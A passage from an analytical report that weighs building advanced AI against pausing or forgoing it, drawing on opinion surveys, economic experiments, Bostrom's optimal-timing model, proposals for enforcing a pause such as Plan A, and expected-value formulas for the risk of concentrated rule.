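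In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a broader survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and found more mixed views. Nearly three-quarters thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern. Yet about 38% wanted AI to progress faster, while 35% wanted it to slow down. Many researchers seem to fear concentrated power and still think AI is worth building.

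The Delphi participants held AI developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with most of the risks. For power centralisation, this means relying on the organisations that stand to gain the power. The participants rated AI users as extremely vulnerable to power centralisation, but gave users and the wider public little responsibility for preventing harm because they have little means to prevent it. The study is evidence about how likely and how harmful concentration might be, but it didn't ask about AI's benefits or a world without AI, so it can't show whether having no AI would be better.

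### Public opinion

Surveys of ordinary people mostly find support for slowing AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked 3,128 US adults to choose between two policies. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Because respondents were told that the rules might slow development, the result is more informative than a poll asking only whether people favour safety.

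In Britain, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty percent said they would support a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. Only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. It reported that a combined 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. The condition that AI be "controllable" doesn't specify who would control it. A small group planning to rule would also want its AI to be safe and controllable, so someone worried about dictatorship might not be reassured when developers met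 that condition.

Pollsters seldom ask whether people would rather AI didn't exist. The answers would be hard to use here, because the no-AI scenario in this report still includes today's AI. Whether someone likes chatbots doesn't show whether they want AI development to continue, since a person who hates them might still want a future system to cure dementia. Questions about banning superhuman AI come closer to the right comparison, but pollsters rarely tell respondents what drawbacks a ban would have or who would run the AI without one.

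People who distrust companies with AI don't necessarily trust governments instead. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of 5,410 American adults. About 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. This fits Buterin's result, in which voters rejected every monopolist he offered.

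Attitudes toward AI vary widely between countries. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The share who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, and was 44% in the United States.

Pew also asked people whether they trusted foreign powers to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own country to do so, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, the two powers people trusted least. An Indian who is comfortable with Indian regulation might feel differently about officials in Washington or Beijing making the decisions.

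Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, against 39% in rich countries. People in emerging economies may have more to gain from AI because they have worse hospitals and fewer teachers, or they may have heard less about its dangers. Either way, a poll of Americans is a poor guide to what most people in the world want.

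### How much income a vote is worth

In *Estimating the Value of Democracy* (2023), Alícia Adserà, Andreu Arenas and Carles Boix asked people, without mentioning AI, to weigh self-government against wealth. A generous ruler would offer that trade, and none of the surveys above asked about it. The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two imaginary societies. One might have free elections, a modest income and poor public health care, and the other no elections, a higher income and good health care. Because the researchers varied the features at random and asked many people to choose, they could work out how much each feature affected the choices.

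Participants in Brazil, France and the United States would, on average, have needed at least three times as much income to be willing to live in a country without democracy. This suggests that voters would not give up their rights for a small increase in income.

But that amount is finite, and AI might raise incomes by enough to meet it. If output grew a hundredfold and a ruler shared even a tenth of that growth equally, people's incomes would rise about tenfold, well past the average participant's threshold. Dean Ball's view that no amount of growth would make up for the loss of autonomy is therefore probably stricter than most people's, although there may be a minority who would refuse any sum, which an average would not show.

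The imaginary autocracies in the experiment were also much less frightening than a permanent world ruler would be. Participants could reasonably picture a place like Singapore, where people can move to a neighbouring country and the government might reform. They might ask for far more money if nobody could ever leave or change the government. But some might accept less if the ruler could also cure their child. Researchers could test both possibilities quite cheaply in a conjoint experiment, though participants would be putting a price on something they had never seen.

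### Paying for everyone to stop

People can use a product willingly and still wish it didn't exist, so wide use of AI doesn't show that people would choose a world with it. Economists often prefer to study what people do rather than what they say, and by that test AI looks popular, since hundreds of millions of people use it every week and many of them pay for it.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues showed this in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). The researchers asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They also asked what it would be worth to them to have other students at their university deactivate too. Some of the choices could be carried out, which gave students a reason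 to answer honestly.

The average user wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if no one else quit. The average user was instead willing to pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, quit TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

These answers are consistent once the harm of being left out enters the calculation. Write U(use, others use) for a student's wellbeing when she and everyone else are on TikTok, and so on for the other cases. The two results for TikTok are

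U(use, others use) − U(quit, others use) = $59

U(use, others use) − U(quit, others quit) = −$28

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U(quit, others quit) − U(quit, others use) = $87. So a student who isn't on TikTok is $87 worse off if everyone else is on it. For Instagram the figure is $57. A standard estimate of the apps' value would include the $59 as a benefit to users, even though much of it is only relief from a harm the app causes. In the experiment, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platforms existed.

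AI could create the same kind of trap. A student may use a chatbot because her classmates do, a company may automate because its rival has, and a government may buy autonomous weapons because its neighbour is buying them. Each might prefer that nobody had the technology but still refuse to give it up alone. Developers who say they can't slow down unless others do are describing this kind of trap.

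Nobody appears to have run the full experiment for AI. The nearest equivalent is *The Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), by Bursztyn, Alex Imas and colleagues, which studied American parents of teenagers. Parents were willing to pay more for unrestricted AI tools for their own child when more of the other teenagers had them. When the researchers told parents about possible harms to learning, demand for the tools didn't fall, but support for banning AI in schools rose. This is consistent with parents fearing that their own child would be left behind, but it doesn't show that they would pay to get rid of AI altogether.

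A proper test could ask what people would pay, or demand to be paid, for their whole town to go without AI for a month, though even that would only measure the value of present systems. The comparison with social media is also imperfect, because someone who never uses AI can still benefit from a drug it discovered, whereas someone who never uses TikTok gets very little from it. The experiment is a good reason not to treat ChatGPT's popularity as proof that people are better off with AI, but it is no reason to assume they are worse off.

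### Preferences about unfamiliar worlds

People tend to prefer the world they already know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), using a thought experiment about a machine that simulates a pleasant life. Most people say they wouldn't plug themselves in. De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he gave no details of their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he said they were prisoners in real life, 87% did, and even when he said they were rich artists in Monaco, half did.

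The groups were small, but the same preference for the familiar probably affects polls about AI. Voters in today's democracies compare a familiar life with an alarming one. People born under a mild AI ruler might be just as reluctant to give up their doctors and incomes for elections they had never voted in. A fair survey would ask respondents to choose from both starting points. Those who chose to keep whichever life they started with would mostly be showing a dislike of change.

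Waiting to ask people who had lived under such a ruler would not be enough either, because they might be afraid to answer honestly. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of people said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly. They then used a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. Half the participants see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same list with a sensitive one added. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement. With this method, estimated support for the party fell to between 50% and 70%.

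If a ruler had AI that could read every message, people would be even less likely to answer surveys honestly. Some might also sincerely lower their hopes to fit what the ruler allowed. High approval under an unaccountable ruler would therefore be weak evidence that people were doing well. Surveys taken beforehand at least reach people who can safely say they would refuse such rule.

The weight a survey deserves depends on what it asks. Most people have no special knowledge of whether a ruler with an AI workforce would be cruel, or whether rivals would catch up with him, so a poll adds little to the evidence from history and economics on those points. But they know more than any expert about how much they would give up to avoid living at someone else's mercy. A judgement about AI should take their answers to that question seriously, while allowing that the answers would probably change with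 experience. It should also consider people's circumstances, since a healthy voter in France and a Nigerian mother whose child has malaria may weigh a ten-year wait very differently.

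## Estimates of the alternatives: no AI, delay and shared control

How much a ten-year delay in advanced AI would harm a Nigerian mother depends on what her doctors could learn and afford in those years without it. The no-AI baseline would also change over time, because people would keep building clinics and getting richer, and rulers would keep jailing their critics.

### The world without advanced AI

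Without advanced AI, people would probably still come to live longer than they do now. The United Nations put global life expectancy at about 73 years in *World Population Prospects 2024* and projected about 77 by the mid-2050s. Some of the gains need no new science. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, mostly young African children, although an insecticide-treated bed net costs only a few dollars.

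They would probably get richer too, though perhaps more slowly than before. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years. But Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that American research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to maintain the same growth. The UN expects world population to start falling in the 2080s, which would eventually mean fewer researchers. Present AI systems might partly make up for this.

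Politically, power would stay fairly spread out. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world income and that global income inequality is falling. But the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 72% of people lived in autocracies, the highest share since 1978.

Other disasters could also cut short a future without AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that humanity has a one in six chance of extinction or other permanent ruin within a century, with AI as the largest danger. Without AI, his remaining guesses combine to about 9%, mostly from engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has foreseen. Forecasters with good track records are much less worried. In a tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, their median estimate was a 0.01% chance that an engineered disease would cause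 human extinction by 2100, while specialists in the subject estimated 1%. AI could help to prevent such a disease or help someone to make it, so it isn't obvious whether this risk is a reason for or against going without AI.

### What people would forgo

The growth forecasts mentioned earlier differ by far more than a factor of ten. The table shows what some of them would mean for world output, assuming it would grow by 3% a year without AI.

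| Forecast | Yearly growth | Output after 20 years, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 3% | 1.8 times |
| International Monetary Fund | 3.2% | 1.9 times |
| OECD, high estimate | 4.3% | 2.3 times |
| Amodei, low estimate | 10% | 6.7 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 190 times |

The low forecasts mostly describe the spread of AI much like today's, which would still be available in the no-AI baseline. Someone who believes them should expect a ban on more capable AI to sacrifice very little benefit, but should also doubt that AI could let a few people rule the world. The high forecasts assume AI that can do nearly all work, as do the worst fears about power. It would be inconsistent to combine the small benefits in the low forecasts with the large dangers.

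Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants to slow AI development, gives the highest figure. He thinks output could double every year even if governments deliberately held AI back, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Health matters more than output to many people. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Each year's delay would lead to that many additional deaths only if AI eventually prevented every death. If AI would one day prevent half of them, and the treatments took 20 years to reach everyone, a one-year delay would lead to about 31 million additional deaths, spread over the 20 years, and a ten-year delay to about 310 million.

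Nobody knows whether half is realistic. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. But new drugs still have to go through trials, and most people die of diseases of old age that may be very hard to treat.

### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, but he argues for building it fairly soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die at once from an operation but will die anyway without it.

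He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy goes up when

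(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. A more general version is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are how good a year of life is before and after.

Waiting might make the launch safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years of safety research, while people go on dying at the rate m₀. The delay that gives the longest expected life is

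t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. In other words, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), because beyond that point ordinary deaths cost more than further research saves. The table applies the formula with his lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years. Each column shows how much of the remaining risk a year of research removes.

| Risk if launched today | 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
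|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | No delay | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Wait until the risk is | 69% | 32% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

The longest waits are in the middle of the table, because waiting helps little if research removes almost none of the risk, and the work is soon finished if research removes nearly all of it each year. The bottom row is more alarming because, when safety improves by 5% a year, the calculated optimum is to launch with a 32% chance that everyone dies.

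Bostrom then considers other factors and finds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, as does reluctance to gamble with one's life. A better life after the launch shortens it, as does giving extra weight to the interests of people who are old, ill or poor, because they have more to gain from an early launch.

He also expects safety research to go much faster once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it directly. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan would therefore be to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

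These estimates depend on how fast research removes risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates what a regulator could promise without knowing that rate. In his scenario, rushing carries a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control over AI. A lab could cut this to 8%, with no more than a year's delay, if it first put all its computing power into safety and then repeated its planned development with part of its growing supply of chips. But if research were less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep the monthly danger under his limit without a longer delay. His inputs are other people's guesses, so the result is better evidence that the research rate matters than that 8% is achievable.

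### If people survive as subjects

The main risk Bostrom considers is that everybody dies. A ruler whom nobody can remove would leave people alive, so in Bostrom's formula such rule would lower q₁, the quality of life afterwards. With 1,400 years to live, people would still be better off than without AI if the loss of freedom left each year worth more than about 3% of a year today. If life lasted only 60 years, each year would have to be worth at least 67% of a year today.

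Someone who thinks life under a master would be much worse but still worth living would therefore accept one under the first assumption and perhaps not under the second.

The formula does not apply if life under the ruler is worse than no life at all, because Bostrom assumes that both quality weights are positive. A very long life would then be worse than a short one, just as 1,400 years in a torturer's prison would be worse than ten.

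A ruler could also keep the medicine for his friends. Suppose 1% of people got 1,400 years and the rest kept their usual 40, each worth a tenth less because they had lost their freedom. The average would rise from 40 good years to the equivalent of nearly 50, although 99% of people would be worse off. Bostrom's paper leaves out most questions about who gets the benefits, but whether this outcome is better than no AI depends on them.

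The risk of subjection also affects how long to delay advanced AI. Research that makes AI obey its operators reduces the chance of an AI takeover, but it does nothing to stop the operators from ruling everyone else. A delay would reduce the danger from operators only if people used the time to train auditors, pass laws and divide control of the systems. If they handed all the research to a secret military project, the delay could make extinction less likely but dictatorship more likely.

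### Objections to the calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusion reckless. He objects in *Full speed ahead!* that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

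His demand for consent applies at least as strongly to concentrated rule. Unlike a patient who chooses a risky operation for herself, a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for eight billion people, and if it ends up in charge, it also chooses their government.

The life-expectancy formula also gives a 97% chance that everyone dies the same score as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Most of us would call that plan mass murder. The 97% risk of extinction is even worse if we care at all about humanity continuing.

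Bostrom claims only that life expectancy would rise under his assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says the person-affecting view could be one part of a more plausible moral view. Read that way, the paper is useful because it estimates a loss from delay that advocates of a pause often leave out, but it can't show that accepting this loss would be wrong.

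### Who would enforce a ban

The no-AI baseline needs no enforcement when it is used only for comparison, but achieving it would require a lasting ban and an actor powerful enough to uphold it.

A pause becomes harder to enforce as chips and training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the number falls by two-thirds each year. After ten years, two chips would be enough. Inspectors can easily find a data centre the size of a small city, but to find two chips they would have to search people's homes. To avoid such searches, governments would have to stop scientists from discovering or sharing better methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) warns that halting this progress completely could require authoritarian-seeming measures or a slowdown of the whole economy. Bostrom also worries that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause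 could push the world towards totalitarianism.

Some supporters of a ban accept much of this. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a commenter proposed security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

A shorter ban would need far less power. Only a few companies can design the best AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so governments could control new supplies without watching ordinary citizens. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent. It monitors nuclear material around the world with about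 2,500 staff and no army, and it hasn't become a world government, though it couldn't stop North Korea from building a bomb.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would track chips, limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The research limits go further than inspecting data centres, and would need careful supervision to keep governments from using them against critics.

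Even a modest agreement may get harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together while their stocks of chips keep growing. With more chips, a country that cheated could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the response time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed costs more than the pause is worth to the countries. If monitoring costs half as much, this happens after 32 months.

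These dates depend on invented national payoffs. But growing computing power limits how long an agreement can last, so one that also limited new chips should last longer. It would be more intrusive, though, and would delay more of AI's benefits.

Judging by these arguments, a pause of some years wouldn't require concentrated power, but a permanent ban might. If it did, the enforcers' power would count against choosing no AI, because people could give up the benefits of AI to avoid an unaccountable ruler and still end up with one, though a less capable one.

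### The safety case for concentration

Sharing control of advanced AI has its own dangers, and 80,000 Hours lists the possibility that concentrating power would reduce them as one argument against worrying about concentration. The most obvious danger is misuse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that scientists had discovered an easy way to make nuclear bombs from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be 8,000 attackers. He concludes that a world with such a technology could survive only with extremely effective policing and some form of global government.

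A race to build advanced AI is another danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can go faster by taking less care. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, because each team has more reason to neglect safety in order to win. A single project would have no rivals to beat, so it could stop and check its work.

Competition between states could also end in war. A government that expected its rival to have unbeatable weapons within a year might attack the rival's data centres while it still could. Once one side had won, it would have no rival left to race or fight.

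Trying to become the single ruler might cause the war that such a ruler is meant to prevent. A single project would also have no rival able to check its systems.

The danger of misuse and Seth Herd's case for a secure ruler are mainly arguments against giving everyone a superintelligence. A country could own a single one and still let its legislature, courts and voters decide what it may do. Or two countries could each hold half of the codes needed to change it. Such arrangements could fail, however.

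Even if a dictatorship with advanced AI were safer than a world in which thousands of groups could use AI to make plagues, it might be worse than never building AI. If both outcomes look terrible, the case for a ban is stronger.

### Making defence cheaper

Vitalik Buterin's polls found more support for delay than for monopoly. His 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, proposes an alternative to both that he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge of them.

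Buterin's examples include better air filters, faster vaccines, more secure software, and tools that help people check what they read. Suppose each person with an engineered virus would infect three others on average, but filters and vaccines cut this by 70%. Each case would then cause 0.9 new ones, and the outbreak would die out. Stopping it would not require watching every laboratory, which would weaken one of the main arguments for a single controller.

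Open-weight models raise the same problem. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* treats them as protection against concentrated power only when combined with strong defences against misuse.

Defences take time to build, however, and may do little against a superintelligence that invents an attack nobody had prepared for, or against a government that already controls the police and the power supply. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin later suggested adding an emergency brake, in which AI chips for large data centres would stop unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Each approval would apply to every chip or to none. The bodies could therefore shut down most of the world's AI for a year or two, but they couldn't exempt their own chips, so the veto wouldn't give them sole control of AI.

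### A plan to slow down and spread power

In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors published Plan A, the most detailed proposal so far for combining delay with shared control. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The United States and China would agree to jointly supervise the supply of chips and to keep nearly all of them in data centres that both could inspect. Companies would keep building AI, under a limit on its abilities that rose at the same pace in both countries. Kokotajlo wants the companies to publish "everything but the model weights", as he told Axios in *First look*, so that outsiders could check their work. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts, then spend several years using those systems to make superintelligence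 safe.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to wait much longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might build something decisive in a little over a decade. Dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics would also continue during the wait.

In the scenario that *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes, the plan would give up surprisingly little. Output roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, with a payment to every citizen replacing wages. If growth were that fast, a slowdown would forgo much less than Bostrom's calculation suggests, because doctors could use expert-level AI during the pause. If growth were slower, the number of lives lost would be closer to the figures above.

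Critics doubt that the two governments would sign. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the plan would let Chinese companies catch up, which would attract Beijing but probably be unacceptable to Washington. A deal that preserved America's lead would attract Washington but probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection, that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. Each side could wreck the other's data centres but would lose its own, and short of that their leaders would just bargain and threaten. The critic also fears surveillance, because the plan would ban more advanced open-weight models and give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask an AI. It reserves about 100,000 chips, roughly one in a million, for consumer services that must delete users' questions.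 Up to 100 billion chips would have no such rule.

Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work without the open-weight ban and with far more private use. He thinks surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments raced ahead in secret, since under Plan A more companies in more countries would have advanced AI and the public could see how they trained it. Another commenter was unconvinced, and argued that whoever carried out the plan would always benefit more from a version without the protections.

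A deal could also make existing dictatorships permanent. In Astral Codex Ten's account, each country might give its AI its own values, and AI would eventually control nuclear weapons so that nobody could use them in a coup. Safeguards that protect an elected president from a coup might also protect an unelected ruler. China's government, which rules about a sixth of the world's people, would no longer have to fear falling behind freer rivals, and that fear has been one of the few pressures on autocracies to reform. If the deal gave each government a lasting share of resources in space, far more people might one day live under the heirs of today's autocrats than live on Earth now.

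The deal wouldn't create those autocracies, and their rulers could probably get advanced AI without it. Negotiators might ask for a right to emigrate, or for terms that expire unless renewed, though a dictator would have good reason to refuse. Plan A might therefore reduce the chance that one person rules everyone but raise the chance that several unaccountable governments last. That is probably much better for a citizen of a democracy than losing a race to a single world ruler, but it might be worse than no advanced AI for someone in Beijing who hopes that her grandchildren will be able to vote.

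## Decision models: combining the evidence in one judgement

Judging a trade-off like Plan A's, or comparing the plan with never building advanced AI, requires considering both how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. The usual method is to calculate the expected value by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results. People mostly disagree about which values and probabilities to use.

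### The break-even probability

Let the no-AI baseline have a value of 0. AI under shared control is worth B, a positive number, and AI under a few unaccountable rulers is worth C, which could be positive or negative. If p is the probability of concentrated rule, building AI has an expected value of

(1 − p) × B + p × C

If C is zero or more, no value of p makes this total negative. Someone who thinks people would be at least as well off under a few rulers as they would be without AI therefore can't object to building it on these grounds, even if concentrated rule is likely. They would still have good reason to want shared control. If C is negative, the total reaches zero when

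p = B / (B − C)

This is the break-even probability, so building AI is the better bet only if the real probability is lower.

| Value of concentrated rule (C), when B = 10 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | None: building AI is always better |
| −2 | 83% |
| −10 | 50% |
| −90 | 10% |
| −990 | 1% |

The invented scores near the start of this report were 50 for no AI, 90 for shared control and 20 for harsh rule. Relative to no AI, B is 40 and C is −30, so the break-even probability of harsh rule is 57%.

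The writer nonplus guessed there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. At that probability, building AI is a good bet under the formula if concentrated rule would be less than about 3.3 times as bad as shared control would be good.

C is an average over many possible rulers, and a small chance of a monstrous one can change its sign. Seth Herd put the chance of a truly horrible outcome under a secure ruler at 1% to 10%. If a horrible outcome is worth −200 and any other is worth 10, C is 7.9 at a 1% chance and −11 at a 10% chance, and it is negative above about 4.8%. With these values, Herd's range is too wide to settle whether concentrated rule is better or worse than no AI.

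Anyone unsure about C should average its possible values before using the formula. If −10 and −990 seem equally likely, the average is −500 and the break-even probability is about 2%. Averaging the two break-even probabilities in the table, 50% and 1%, would wrongly give about 25%.

A real decision would also have to account for the risk of AI takeover. Suppose B is 10, C is −10 and a takeover is worth −90. A 5% chance of takeover then cuts the break-even probability of concentrated rule from 50% to 25%.

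### Riches against freedom

C has at least two parts, the consumption people gain from AI and the freedom and safety they lose to the ruler. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones provides a method for the first part. He asks how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for faster growth, and his answer depends mainly on how much people benefit from becoming much richer.

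An extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Jones represents this with a standard formula for wellbeing, or utility:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person, with today's American average set at 1. Being dead has a utility of zero, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than that. Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

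*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and describes this range as wide enough to cover the reasonable empirical estimates. Jones also tries a value of 3. The table shows how much each increase in consumption would be worth according to the formula.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Ten times today's consumption | A hundred times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 9.9 | No limit |
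| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.495 | 0.49995 | 0.5 |

For scale, Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption, so a year of life today is worth 6 in the table's units.

In Jones's simplest model, running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, the ratio of the two rates. With logarithmic utility, this means running the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't start at all with either utility function. Jones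 says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

He then considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%. The highest acceptable risk is 35% when utility is almost logarithmic, 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. Even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk when γ is 2. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Longer lives justify much more extinction risk than extra goods do, because the gain and the possible loss are then both measured in years of life.

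Jones's cutoff is a special case of the break-even formula in which C is the loss of everyone's life. He doesn't consider rulers, so the following adaptation is this report's own.

Let G be the yearly gain from extra consumption and F the yearly loss of freedom and safety under a few rulers, both in the same units as the table. If the rulers let people consume as much as they would under shared control, B is G, C is G − F, and the break-even probability is G / F. If the rulers keep all the gains for themselves, B is still G, but C is −F and the break-even probability is G / (G + F). The next table assumes that AI raises consumption tenfold.

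| Yearly loss of freedom and safety (F) | Generous ruler, γ = 1 | Generous ruler, γ = 2 | Ruler who shares nothing, γ = 1 | Ruler who shares nothing, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 90% | 70% | 47% |
| 3 | 77% | 30% | 43% | 23% |
| 6 | 38% | 15% | 28% | 13% |
| 30 | 8% | 3% | 7% | 3% |

A loss of 6 with nothing in return makes a year of life worth no more than being dead. A loss of 30 would mean something like constant torture, and the ruler's generosity with money would then hardly matter.

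The table gives a new reason to take Dean Ball's view seriously. His view doesn't require placing an infinite value on autonomy, though it may seem to. If γ is 2, unlimited wealth is worth only 1 unit a year, so anyone who thinks subjection would reduce the value of a year of life by more than a sixth should agree with him about growth.

Ball also rejects scientific discovery as compensation, which is harder to defend because discoveries can lengthen life. Suppose people would live another 40 years without AI, but another 80 under the ruler with ten times the consumption. If γ is 2, they are better off under the ruler as long as F is below 3.9. Without the extra years, F would have to be below 0.9. So a ruler could compensate for much more lost freedom with medicine than with money, provided that he let everyone have the medicine.

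In the experiment described earlier, people needed at least three times their income to do without democracy, which gives a rough lower estimate of F. Tripling consumption is worth 1.1 units if γ is 1 and 0.67 if γ is 2. F would probably be higher for a permanent ruler whom nobody could escape.

### How long the rule lasts

Eight years of bad government and eight thousand should not count the same. Suppose people lose c in each year of concentrated rule, the regime has a yearly chance h of ending, and r is the discount rate, the rate at which the decision-maker counts future wellbeing for less. The total expected loss is

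c / (r + h)

The table uses the yearly rates that Geddes and colleagues found for military regimes (13%) and monarchies (2%), and shows the total loss in present years of that loss.

| Yearly chance that the regime ends | r = 2% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| 2% | 25 | 48 |
| 0% (complete lock-in) | 50 | 1,000 |

If AI removed a regime's 2% yearly chance of collapse, it would double the loss from that regime's rule for someone with a discount rate of 2%. For someone with a rate of 0.1%, it would multiply the loss by about 21.

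The rates in the table are probably too optimistic, because when an autocracy collapses, another replaces it more than half the time. If half of collapses led to accountable government, a 2% chance of collapse would mean a 1% chance of accountable government. The loss would then equal 33 present years at the higher discount rate and 91 at the lower.

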